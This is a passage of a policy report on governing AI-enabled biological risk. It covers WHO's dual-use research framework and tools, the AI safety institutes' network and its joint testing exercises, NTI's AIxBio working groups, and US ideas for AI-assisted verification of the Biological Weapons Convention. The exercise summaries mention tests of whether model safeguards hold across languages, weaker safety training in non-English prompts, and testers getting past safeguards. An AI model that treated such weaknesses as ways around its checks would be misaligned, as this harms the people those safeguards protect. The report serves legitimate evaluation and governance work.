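The practical part consists largely of seven checklists, for national governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers and editors, civil society, and the private sector. Other passages cover standard-setting bodies, educators and international organisations. WHO wants checks at every stage of research, from project design and funding applications to publication, because it thinks no single group can manage these risks alone.

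The framework includes AI, along with chemistry and nanotechnology, among the fields converging with the life sciences. WHO warned that risks where these fields meet might fall outside existing rules. It gave the example of someone misusing drug-discovery software to identify toxic molecules, and it also mentioned AI's role in information warfare. The seven worked scenarios cover subjects such as gene therapy, DNA synthesis and gene drives, and none is mainly about AI. WHO issued the framework in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its drafters are very unlikely to have considered a chatbot that helps a novice troubleshoot a failed experiment.

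WHO said it would evaluate new developments in science and technology about three to five years after publishing the framework and use the results to review the text. That period began in September 2025 and ends in September 2027. The review is probably the best opportunity an institute has at WHO, because the framework already covers AI in principle and nobody would have to negotiate a new topic first. WHO put a draft of the original version online for a three-week public consultation. If it does so again, AISI could comment like anyone else.

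### The pilot in Uganda and the self-assessment tool

Uganda piloted the framework. WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* introduces the pilot by describing the convergence of life sciences, biotechnology and AI as a powerful opportunity that also carries risks of misuse. The pilot led to a report, *Mitigating biorisks and governing dual-use research in Uganda*, which WHO lists in *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*. WHO's short descriptions do not indicate whether the Ugandans examined any AI tool.

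WHO built a self-assessment tool from the framework, called the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool (BRIET). It gives users a risk score, recommended actions and an assessment of their capacities. WHO described the tool as forthcoming in February 2026, and Pandora Report had announced its launch by September.

Malaysia used it in between, at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur described in WHO's *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop* (2026). People from government, universities, research institutions, industry and the defence sector mapped the country's life sciences research, assessed its laws and governance, looked for gaps in safety, security and oversight, and evaluated the competence of its workforce. The results will feed into a national report, which Malaysia plans to follow with policies on dual-use research and stronger oversight within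 institutions.

It is unconfirmed whether any item in BRIET concerns AI models. The descriptions by WHO, UNIDIR and Pandora Report do not mention any, and WHO listed biotechnology, genomics and synthetic biology as the fast-moving fields, but not AI, in its account of the Malaysian workshop.

Even with such an item, a score would need careful interpretation, because BRIET measures how well a country or institution governs its research, and users assess themselves. A country with excellent laboratory oversight could score well even though anyone there with an internet connection could download an open-weight model. Its government would learn something useful about its laboratories but very little about what that model could help an amateur do.

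### The expert group

WHO takes advice on all this from a technical advisory group, TAG-RULS DUR for short. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences* sets out four functions for its 20 members:

- make recommendations to WHO on the scientific, technical and strategic aspects of biorisks and dual-use research;
- identify gaps and opportunities, and recommend priorities;
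- advise on WHO's own project on the responsible use of the life sciences;
- advise, if WHO asks, on a reporting mechanism for biorisks and dual-use research.

The last function matters most for a link. WHO could ask the group how an institute should report a finding about a model, and the group could answer within its current mandate. The BWC's draft mechanism has no equivalent.

WHO wanted the group's expertise to include AI. The members it lists come mostly from biosafety, public health, laboratory science and law, and none has a job title in AI. They do come from many countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda, which have no institute in the network. One member works at Tianjin University in China.

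By mid-2024 the group had split into four working groups, covering advances in science and technology, putting biorisk management into practice, education and training, and support for oversight. The science and technology group would be the obvious place to discuss an institute's results. However, the agenda for the meeting of 25 June 2024 shows a 90-minute session in which all four groups reported back behind closed doors in 35 minutes (WHO, 2024). Discussing an uplift study would take much longer, since members would have to understand who took part, what they attempted and what the comparison group had access to.

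WHO lists reports of five meetings between January 2024 and January 2025, each published between ten weeks and just over five months after the meeting. This is much faster than a five-year review cycle, but a developer can release a new model in the same time. WHO lists no reports of later meetings, but the group was active for at least part of the period since then, because WHO thanked it for help with guidance issued in February 2026. Members are appointed for two years. If their appointments began with the first meeting, they would have ended in early 2026, and the group's page does not show whether WHO renewed them.

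### What WHO has said about AI since 2022

WHO has mentioned AI several times since the framework, usually as one item in a list of new technologies. According to The Microbiologist, its updated guidance on laboratory biosecurity covers ways to reduce risks from AI, as well as cybersecurity and genetic modification of pathogens. In September 2025 WHO met scientific publishers and journal editors, who discussed AI as one of the things making dual-use research harder to assess. *Governance of dual-use research*, WHO's report of that meeting, calls for more expertise in emerging fields and better management of sensitive data and code. Both points are relevant to biological models, whose developers often publish the code and say what data they trained on.

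WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) surprisingly does not mention AI. WHO dated it 5 February 2026, the day UNIDIR and the BWC's support unit held their webinar on frontier AI. Its seven questions cover governments, laboratory leaders, research institutions, biodefence scientists, editors, companies, and the public and young people. WHO wrote it partly to explain the role of groups the framework had said little about, and AI developers would have been an obvious choice. But the answer on the private sector covers only companies "operating in the life sciences domain".

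WHO therefore accepts that AI changes biological risk, but it does not appear to have taken up any institute's findings in public. The training course could also draw on those findings, but perhaps does not yet. WHO offers it free in seven languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and by September 2026 it had more than 1,000 learners and had awarded 237 certificates, according to Pandora Report. A lesson on how to read an AI evaluation would reach laboratory staff and regulators whom the institutes are unlikely to meet, though not yet in large numbers.

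### How an institute could connect

An invitation to the advisory group would be the quickest route. To become a member, an evaluator would have to answer a call for experts, and WHO would make the appointment. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government. Working for a government does not in itself disqualify someone, since the membership list includes a scientist from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and an official of the Canadian government.

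WHO's conflict-of-interest rules would be harder to satisfy. In the BWC talks, the American delegate argued that a declared interest need not disqualify an expert. WHO requires members to be free of any real, potential or apparent conflict, and its secretariat checks their declarations before they take part. An evaluator whose employer relies on developers for access to models might well have an apparent conflict. Observer status would be easier to arrange, because WHO's usual terms for such groups allow it to invite representatives of government bodies to open sessions. But an observer would miss the closed sessions, where the working groups reported in June 2024.

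Designation as a WHO collaborating centre would create a more lasting tie. A collaborating centre is an institution that WHO's Director-General appoints to carry out work that supports WHO's programmes. WHO's rules normally require at least two years of successful joint work beforehand. The institution and WHO agree terms of reference and a work plan, and WHO consults the national government. The designation lasts up to four years and is renewable. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore, whose deputy director sits on the advisory group, is already a collaborating centre with a closely related purpose.

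AISI could probably meet the scientific requirements for designation, but it would have to find a unit at WHO willing to work with it. If the two began working together at the end of 2026, AISI could not expect designation before the end of 2028, well after the BWC's Review Conference. WHO designates individual institutions, so the institutes' network probably could not apply. The main benefit would be the work plan, which could commit AISI to answer WHO's questions as well as supply findings. Designation would not oblige AISI to hand over confidential results, and it would bring no money from WHO.

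WHO could add a module on AI to BRIET without a treaty or a vote of member states, because it owns the tool. The module might include questions about whether a country's review boards consider AI assistance when they assess an experiment, or whether any official knows whom to consult about an institute's finding. The institutes could help write the questions, and governments such as Malaysia's would answer them during an exercise they were already carrying out. This would spread general lessons to many countries with little extra work, but it would not convey findings about particular models or give governments a way to question the institutes.

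The International Health Regulations (IHR) seem to be the most powerful route because they bind states. Article 4 requires each state party to name a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. Article 6 requires a state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international public health emergency. Article 1 defines an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a lawyer might argue, with some strain, that the release of a very capable model qualifies.

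The argument would probably fail at the next step. Officials decide whether to notify WHO using a set of questions annexed to the Regulations. These cover how serious the public health impact is, how unusual the event is, and the risk of international spread or of restrictions on travel and trade. Officials could not answer any of them from a score on a troubleshooting test. A focal point could still pass on an institute's warning, but it would have no duty to do so, and the WHO staff receiving it work on outbreaks.

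The Regulations would become relevant if people fell ill. Article 7 requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual public health event, whatever its origin, to give WHO all relevant public health information if the event could become an international emergency. If investigators suspected that someone had made a pathogen with a model's help, an institute might be able to tell them what the model could have contributed. That would be valuable, but the purpose of testing models is to give a warning before people fall ill.

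### Where the fit is poor

WHO's guidance is mainly for people who do research and those who oversee them. The institutes worry a good deal about people outside both groups, such as the novice in AISI's studies who has a language model and no laboratory training. That person has no funder, review board or editor, so most of the framework's checkpoints would not apply. Nor would most of them apply to the company that built the model, if it does no biology itself. WHO could extend the framework to AI developers when the framework is next reviewed, but it would be asking health ministries to take an interest in companies that they do not normally supervise.

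WHO also cannot make governments follow its advice. This is a limited objection, because BWC states parties could also ignore their science committee, and Malaysia's plans suggest that voluntary guidance can lead governments to act. But those plans were made at a workshop, and the first test will be whether Malaysia adopts the policies. Voluntary guidance also tends to work best where officials already want to use it, and a government that preferred not to know about its gaps could choose not to use BRIET.

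WHO is cautious about weapons, but it has worked on the subject for decades, and in 1970 it published a report on the health aspects of chemical and biological weapons. In the February 2026 guidance, WHO told biodefence laboratories that applying the framework can support the BWC and its confidence-building measures. It also cited the Tianjin guidelines as an example of a code of ethics. Six months later, BWC delegations were still arguing over mentioning those guidelines.

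WHO and the UN's disarmament office have also jointly led a UN working group on biological risk since 2020, according to UNODA's *About the UN BioRisk Working Group (UN-BRWG)*. The BWC's support unit belongs to the same disarmament office, so a finding that began at WHO could reach the people who serve the convention. But if the finding pointed towards a particular government's laboratories, WHO's officials would have good reason to avoid involvement in order to protect their access to the country. The health route therefore works best for findings about models in general and about amateurs, and worst for findings about government laboratories, which concern the treaty most.

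### Money and the absence of the United States

WHO is short of money. In May 2025 its member states approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed, and by that November WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its workforce by mid-2026. Dual-use research competes with emergencies such as the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had passed 7,000 confirmed cases by September 2026, according to Pandora Report. The framework needed outside help, which the Canadian government provided. Canada has an AI institute in the network, so it would be a plausible donor for an AI module too.

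President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO on 20 January 2025, and the US government has treated the withdrawal as complete since the one-year notice period ended on 22 January 2026. The order also recalled American officials and contractors working with WHO in any capacity. At least three members of the advisory group work at American institutions, but these are two universities and a city hospital system, and the members serve as individuals. The administration would have to make an exception to its policy for CAISI to send an observer or help write a module.

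This is a serious gap, because the five major American developers all have testing agreements with CAISI. AISI could fill part of it, since it also tests leading American models. It could give WHO whatever it publishes about them, but it would probably need the developers' consent, and perhaps the US government's goodwill, to share anything else. WHO would also give the institutes a way to reach governments outside their network. WHO officials briefed Indian laboratory scientists on the framework in December 2024 (*Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences*, WHO, 2025), and China remains a WHO member state. China and the United States both still take part in the BWC's Working Group.

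## The case for leaving evaluation to the institutes and expert groups

To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, an organisation needs access to the model, staff who understand both AI and biology, secure premises, and the freedom to change the test as models improve. National AI institutes have most of these, while the BWC has almost none and WHO has biologists but little else on the list. On this view, international bodies should read the institutes' results and act on them, but not decide what the institutes test or how.

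Access to models would be the hardest of these to replace. Developers give AISI and CAISI access voluntarily, and they would have much less reason to do so if delegates from 190 states, some of them home to competitors, could choose the tests or request the results.

Biological testing also needs people whom an international secretariat would struggle to hire. In November 2024 the United States set up a taskforce on testing AI for national security, with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Its work included chemical and biological security, according to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Such a group can presumably compare a model's answers with secret intelligence about what attackers have tried. The BWC's proposed science mechanism, by contrast,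 would have three full-time posts. Even a test that uses no secret information needs many people. For a joint exercise on languages, Australia drew on researchers from five organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

Secrecy is another reason to leave evaluation to the institutes and expert groups. A good biological test may contain detailed questions and answers about making a weapon. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute, advises evaluators to share such material only with vetted recipients who need it, and to publish a description of how they built and checked the test instead. A committee that had to approve the questions would need to see them, and each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

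A leak would also spoil the test. If the questions end up in a later model's training data, a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers. A test also stops being useful when every leading model scores so well that the results no longer distinguish them. AISI's troubleshooting questions may be approaching that point. An institute can start writing harder questions immediately, but a treaty body would first have to agree that the old ones were too easy, and any government that disliked the likely result could delay that agreement.

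### The institutes' network

The institutes can already compare methods through their international network. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Germany and Italy had signed the summit's statement on AI safety science and were potential members, but neither was among the ten members that first met in San Francisco that November.

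In its founding mission statement, published on 21 November, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. The members chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. The first meeting's agenda had three subjects: synthetic content (AI-generated images, text and sound), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. Biology was not one of them. Governments and philanthropies announced more than $11 million for research, all of it on synthetic content.

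In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and gave the network its present name, which leaves out the word "safety". The United States had been the first chair, and the UK now became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and links it to public trust and the adoption of AI. The founding statement had put more weight on understanding risks and how to reduce them.

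The American account of the network's purpose is more political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The case for leaving evaluation to the institutes rests partly on the claim that they are technical bodies and less political than a meeting of states. That may well be true, but the announcement would give a Chinese or Russian diplomat reason to doubt it.

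China and India are not members of the network. India appears on none of the membership lists from November 2024 to July 2026, although the network planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The network's exercises have tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu, with translators and reviewers from the member institutes.

### What the joint exercises covered

The network has published three joint testing exercises, and in each one the members were mainly studying how to test.

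The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their mathematics scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code and traced the gap to small differences in the length limit on the model's answers and in how the software picked out the final figure. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. In the reading test, the American score was almost ten points above the British one because the American team had worked harder on its instructions to the model.

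In the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK and published in February 2025, members tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. They gave two open-weight models questions in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards, and ran cybersecurity tests on one of the models. A separate AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked its grades. They found discrepancies in several languages, especially ones such as Telugu and Farsi, for which there may be less training data.

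Biology came up in that exercise only as a reason for doing it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where tests need to work in every language. The results have since informed work on biology indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), its guidance on testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The guidance also cites evidence that safety training can weaken when people write to a model in languages other than English.

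The third and largest exercise appeared in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. It tested AI agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The better of the two models reached at most about 57% in any language. The best results for a particular model and type of risk were about 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier exercise with conversational questions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that the two exercises used different models and topics. The AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers on 23% to 28% of tasks, usually by being too lenient.

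The British institute led the cybersecurity half, and the EU AI Office was one of the three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Raising an agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into faults in the test software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated what they could do. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) confirm in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, that the exercise did not focus primarily on the models' capabilities.

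None of the three exercises tested biology, and no network exercise on the subject is public. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* mentions a later joint test by the Singaporean and Korean institutes, but that test was about agents leaking data. Two members could still test biology together without the rest, and the British and American institutes have a memorandum on model testing. Members may also have done joint work they have not announced.

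The network has no public record of joint work on biology. If ten friendly governments have avoided testing biology together because the material is too sensitive, a body of 190 states would find joint testing far harder. But the missing record also weakens the case for deferring to the network on biology, which has to rest on what its members do separately.

### The 2026 document on automated evaluation

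The first guidance document from the network, now called NAAIMES, also does not provide what most biological testing needs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests that software can mark, often using another AI model. It is written for third-party evaluators (testers outside the companies that build the models) and assumes they will use tests that someone else has written.

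Much of its advice would help a biology tester. Evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they run it, and define exactly what it measures. They should check a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement, and record each change they make while trying to get the best performance out of a model. The document also warns that automating can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily mark. This is a danger in biology, where factual knowledge is easier to mark than skill at the bench.

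But the document leaves out safeguard tests, tests of agents, expert assessment of specialised work, and uplift studies, for which it refers readers to guidance from RAND. AISI's published work on biology relies heavily on these methods. The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results, which is where diplomats and health officials most need help. The members plan more guidance, starting with agents, but AISI gives no date for any guidance on biology.

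### Unofficial groups with wider membership

Non-governmental groups reach some of the countries that the network does not. The best known is the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI first convened in 2024 ("AIxBio" refers to the intersection of AI and biology). According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the forum has more than 25 members. Those who chose to be listed include people from Tianjin University, the Indian Institute of Science, a university in Jordan, the AI developer Google DeepMind and the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. The forum has two technical groups, one on biological design tools and the other on risk assessment and evaluations.

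The forum's page also carries regular surveys of new developments, including one published in March 2026 and a later one for the spring. The spring survey reported that protein design tools were improving steadily and that AI coding agents were making computational biology easier. The surveys therefore cover biological models, on which the institutes have published little.

In July 2025 the AIxBio Global Forum issued a statement, *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which NTI later took to a side event at the BWC. The statement argues that AI could lower the barriers for attackers, make the worst possible attack worse, and weaken defences such as disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders. It says AI-designed pathogens more dangerous than natural ones are possible within a few years if developers do not build adequate safeguards, though it calls the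 timeline uncertain.

More than 35 people had signed the statement, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Several signatories work in China, India or Nigeria. Their affiliations are listed "for identification only", so the statement does not commit their employers. The statement calls for national and international action in general terms and does not name the BWC or WHO.

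The workshop that proposed focal points at WHO and the UN focused on the institutes. RAND and NTI held it in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit, under the title "AI Safety Institutes and AIxBio Governance". Participants wanted testers to agree in advance on measurable warning signs, each tied to a response, so that developers could act before anyone fully understood the risk. They also wanted safe substitutes for dangerous experiments, and ways for AI and biosecurity specialists to share information without exposing private data. RAND describes the participants as coming from advanced industrial economies, which makes them a narrower group than the forum's members. RAND published its summary seven months after the workshop, which suggests that informal groups can also be slow.

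In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) reached the most striking agreement through Track II talks, in which experts from two countries meet without officially representing their governments. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) sets out seven priorities, including joint international efforts to assess new biological risks, technical safeguards for AI in biology, and mandatory screening of DNA orders and the customers who place them. The two organisations also agree that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones.

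The statement focuses on keeping biology out of the hands of non-state actors, such as terrorist groups. That focus probably made agreement possible, because neither side had to discuss the other government's laboratories. The institutes worry about much the same people when they study what a novice can do with a model. However, the statement does not mention model testing or the BWC, and it leaves screening to each country's laws.

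### The working group on evaluation practice

In August 2026 NTI moved closer to the institutes' own work by launching the AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. SecureBio, an American non-profit, provides technical input. The participants come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that develop or run biological capability evaluations, and the group covers both general-purpose and biological models. NTI describes it as a standing channel between evaluators who have so far had little technical contact. The group is the only regular exchange on record that brings Chinese evaluators together with American and European ones on biology.

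It has four lines of work.

- The group will work out when two results are comparable, and which settings evaluators must report. Testers do not always say, for instance, whether they ran a model at "high" or "max" reasoning effort, which can change its score.
- It will match what the tests measure to published accounts of how an attack might happen. It will separate cases where AI helps a beginner from cases where it extends what an expert can already do.
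- It will check whether published tests measure what they are supposed to, and whether scores stay stable across repeated runs and different markers. It will also look for important capabilities that nobody tests properly.
- It will spell out what further evidence a decision-maker needs before using a result to change a safeguard, restrict access or release a model.

The group plans four products: a research agenda, a common classification of evaluations, a template for reporting results, and an exercise in interpretation. In the exercise, participants will all decide what they would do about the same finding, which may be hypothetical. They will then examine whether any disagreement comes from how they read the evidence, what they assume about attackers, or how much risk their organisations accept. BWC delegations could learn a good deal from the same exercise, since they are likely to disagree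 for all three reasons and may not notice which one applies.

Participants in the group may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, or laboratory protocols, even with names removed. The group will not run or certify evaluations of individual models, audit companies' safety policies, or make decisions about release. People join by invitation. NTI does not publish the membership list, and participants may not attribute remarks to a person or organisation.

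Without such rules, American and Chinese evaluators could probably not meet on this subject, because either side might break export controls or security laws. But the rules also keep out the evidence that governments would most like to see. A British tester with an alarming unpublished result would have to raise it elsewhere. Outsiders also can't tell whether AISI, CAISI or any Chinese government body takes part, so a foreign ministry would not know how much official expertise lay behind the group's advice.

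NTI intends to publish methodological findings for developers, governments and third-party evaluators, but its plan does not include a way to bring them to the BWC or WHO. Once the template exists, a BWC committee or WHO's advisory group could save a lot of work by adopting it.

### How far the argument holds

In about two years, the institutes and expert groups have run three joint exercises, published a guide to automated testing, and started a technical exchange that includes China. The BWC's Working Group, which states parties decided to set up in 2022, has not yet adopted a final report. This comparison somewhat favors the expert groups, because two non-profits can agree on mandatory DNA screening much more easily than 190 governments can, and the non-profits don't have to enforce it.

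These groups also cannot bind a state or speak for one. If Washington or Beijing finds NTI and CACDA's priorities unacceptable, it does not have to explain why. The network is closer to governments, but its guidance is for evaluators and creates no duties for states. Countries outside all these groups have no right to information from them. An official in Jordan might learn something from the Jordanian member of NTI's forum, but that member attends as an expert, and the Jordanian government has no seat.

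Members' participation also depends on politics at home. The United States chaired the network at its founding but is not listed as a participant in the third exercise. The published accounts do not explain why, and CAISI was hosting the other members again by December 2025. A BWC committee would face the same pressures, but a state that stopped cooperating with it would at least have to do so in front of the other states.

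To "read the results", a treaty body also needs results to be available, and CAISI has stopped publishing its model assessments. In May 2026 NIST restarted a group on chemical and biological security within its consortium of outside organisations, to share new measurement methods. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has released no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements since 2024. A treaty body that relied on published American findings about biology would currently have very little information.

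The institutes' own advice weakens the case against letting international bodies ask questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators must specify an evaluation's purpose beforehand and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The French institute goes further and wants evaluators to start by identifying which decision their work will inform, and for whom. If BWC delegations or health ministries are among the readers, someone has to ask them what they are trying to decide.

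An institute could consider such questions from a treaty body while keeping control of the test, and could refuse any that were badly framed or too dangerous to answer. The arguments from access, secrecy and speed are strong reasons not to let a treaty body direct the testing, but much weaker reasons to stop it from asking questions.

### National law and company safeguards

A more sceptical view is that the argument about channels is a distraction, because the measures most likely to stop an attack are national laws and companies' own safeguards. Developers use biological evaluations to decide whether to strengthen safeguards, limit access, monitor users more closely or change a release. They can do all of this without the Convention or the WHO. AISI measured an improvement in safeguards between two leading systems, and no treaty body had any part in it.

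The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply even to companies unwilling to cooperate, and the BWC and WHO have no comparable powers. A law requiring DNA manufacturers to check orders and customers would also work whichever model an attacker had used, including one that no institute had tested. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* recommends that governments and funders pay for safeguards and promote them through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives, all of which a government could do alone.

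This argument is largely right about where an attacker is likely to be stopped, but safeguards and laws both leave gaps. Testers still get past the safeguards, and a model can be downloaded in countries where a given country's laws don't apply. If one country requires DNA screening and its neighbour does not, an attacker can order DNA from the neighbour. The BWC already obliges its members to prevent biological weapons on their own territory, which gives them a reason to compare their laws and press members with weaker ones to strengthen them.

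National action also needs evidence, and most governments have no institute to produce it. If a health ministry can spare one official, that person would probably do more good drafting a DNA screening law than sitting on a committee in Geneva. But the official would still need to know which steps AI makes easier, and for whom, to persuade a finance minister that the law was worth its cost.

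## The United States proposal to use AI to verify the convention

In September 2025 the United States proposed using AI to help verify whether states are obeying the BWC, whereas the institutes test AI models for possible dangers. The convention has never had a verification system, and the last attempt to negotiate one collapsed in 2001.

People often confuse checks on AI models and the companies that build them with checks on governments, partly because both are described in the same words. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 for stronger evaluation and verification systems and for common standards for testing models. He seems to have meant checks on models and companies, but a delegate who had heard President Trump at the UN a year earlier could easily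 have thought he meant checks on governments.

The tasks do overlap. Both need people who understand biology and AI. One such person is Steph Guerra, a biologist who describes in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) how she built up the US government's capacity to test models for national security weaknesses. Both tasks draw on the same scientific literature and require knowing which steps lead to a weapon and where people get stuck. In both, a government needs to know how often the results are wrong before it acts on them.

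The differences between testing a model and verifying the treaty matter more than the similarities. An evaluator can ask a model the same question ten times and check the answers against known correct ones, usually with the developer's consent. Verifiers have no such answers for a government's secret activities, and a government that is breaking the treaty will hide the evidence. The institutes' uplift studies also concern people without training, whereas a state can hire experts. An error in a model test may lead a developer to delay a product unnecessarily, while an error in verification could lead to a false accusation that a country is making biological weapons.

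### What Trump and DiNanno proposed

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the idea to the Covid-19 pandemic, which he blamed on reckless experiments overseas, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, describes what followed the US proposal. The passage containing the proposal took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department released a plan. The proposal was still a surprise, because the United States had opposed verification mechanisms for more than two decades.

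Thomas DiNanno, the Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, explained the initiative in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime side event. He named several uses for AI:

- improving the confidence-building measures, and helping states to collect the information and fill in the forms;
- flagging research that might be a problem;
- monitoring supply chains relevant to the convention;
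- detecting a biological incident early and investigating it, including attribution, which means working out who was responsible;
- screening DNA orders better, so that hostile buyers cannot get starting materials.

Most of these uses of AI would not verify anything. A state that fills in its forms more efficiently may submit a more complete declaration, but that would not show whether the declaration is true. DiNanno listed supply-chain monitoring and attribution as ways to support national capabilities, and DNA screening checks companies' customers. Flagging research comes closest to verification, if it is applied to other countries' laboratories. DiNanno claimed only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and when he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking and did not mention AI.

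The other speakers came from the Departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy. They talked about using AI to model threats, track pandemics and develop vaccines, mostly at an introductory level. This matched the official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), whose first question was "What exactly is AI?" The Trench's list of departments does not include the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

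The United States did not submit a working paper on the idea to the December meetings. According to CBW Events, only Iran had submitted a paper to the Working Group's August 2026 session by its opening day, and that paper was about attacks on medical and biological facilities. The American delegation raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" when it spoke on verification. It is unconfirmed whether the United States has presented a paper, a pilot or a partner elsewhere in 2026.

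Trump returned to AI at the UN in September 2026, when he called international AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that international cooperation on AI should focus on sharing best practices. A government can oppose rules on AI and still want to use AI to enforce another treaty, but states would at least have to agree on how a shared verification system works.

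The White House may also lack the staff to develop the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (August 2026), relaying a Washington Post article, described a biosecurity team that had shrunk from about 30 people to a small group, including a junior research fellow without access to classified information.

### How AI-assisted checking would work

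DiNanno's list leaves out how such a system would run. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* fills in much of the detail with a scheme of roughly five steps.

1. The system collects the confidence-building reports along with public or commercially available information. This includes laws, budgets, procurement notices, scientific papers, patents, public health reports, and data on trade and research funding.
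2. Language software turns documents in many languages and formats into something comparable. A few machine-readable fields on the reporting forms would make this easier.
3. The system compares what a state has declared with the public record and looks for gaps. It also looks for sudden changes, such as a jump in purchases associated with highly infectious pathogens, or a sharp fall in publications from a laboratory that normally publishes a lot.
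4. The software flags the anomaly, and a human analyst reviews it.
5. If the analyst cannot explain the anomaly, the state concerned receives a notice with the reasons and has time to reply in writing. If questions remain, states can take them up in consultations under Article V.

A flag means that something is unusual and worth asking about. A laboratory may stop publishing because it has begun secret work, or because its director retired and the grant ran out. Georgetown Security Studies Review therefore treats flags as leads rather than letting software judge compliance. Sometimes the analyst may find that a government simply lacked the staff to report properly, in which case the right response would be help with training or money.

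Some of the same methods could work inside a single country. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) examines AI that monitors laboratory activity and AI that helps officials classify goods for export control. These uses avoid the problem of one state inspecting another, but SIPRI notes that capacity varies between countries. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano, outside experts at the US National Defense University, begin their list of uses with genomic surveillance, the search of genetic sequences for signs of unusual engineering.

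Less data is available than the list of sources suggests. In 2025, 113 states parties submitted confidence-building reports, but 74 of them restricted access to theirs. The other 39 reports are public, and they cover about one in five of the treaty's 190 members. A system that states parties ran themselves might also be able to use the restricted reports, but only if the governments that wrote them agreed.

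Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that such a system may flag open, data-rich countries too often and watch others too little. The software has far more chances to find something odd in a country that publishes its procurement notices than in one that publishes nothing. India asked the Working Group in August for any verification arrangement to be equal and non-discriminatory, and a system with this bias would not meet that request even if its designers had no political aims.

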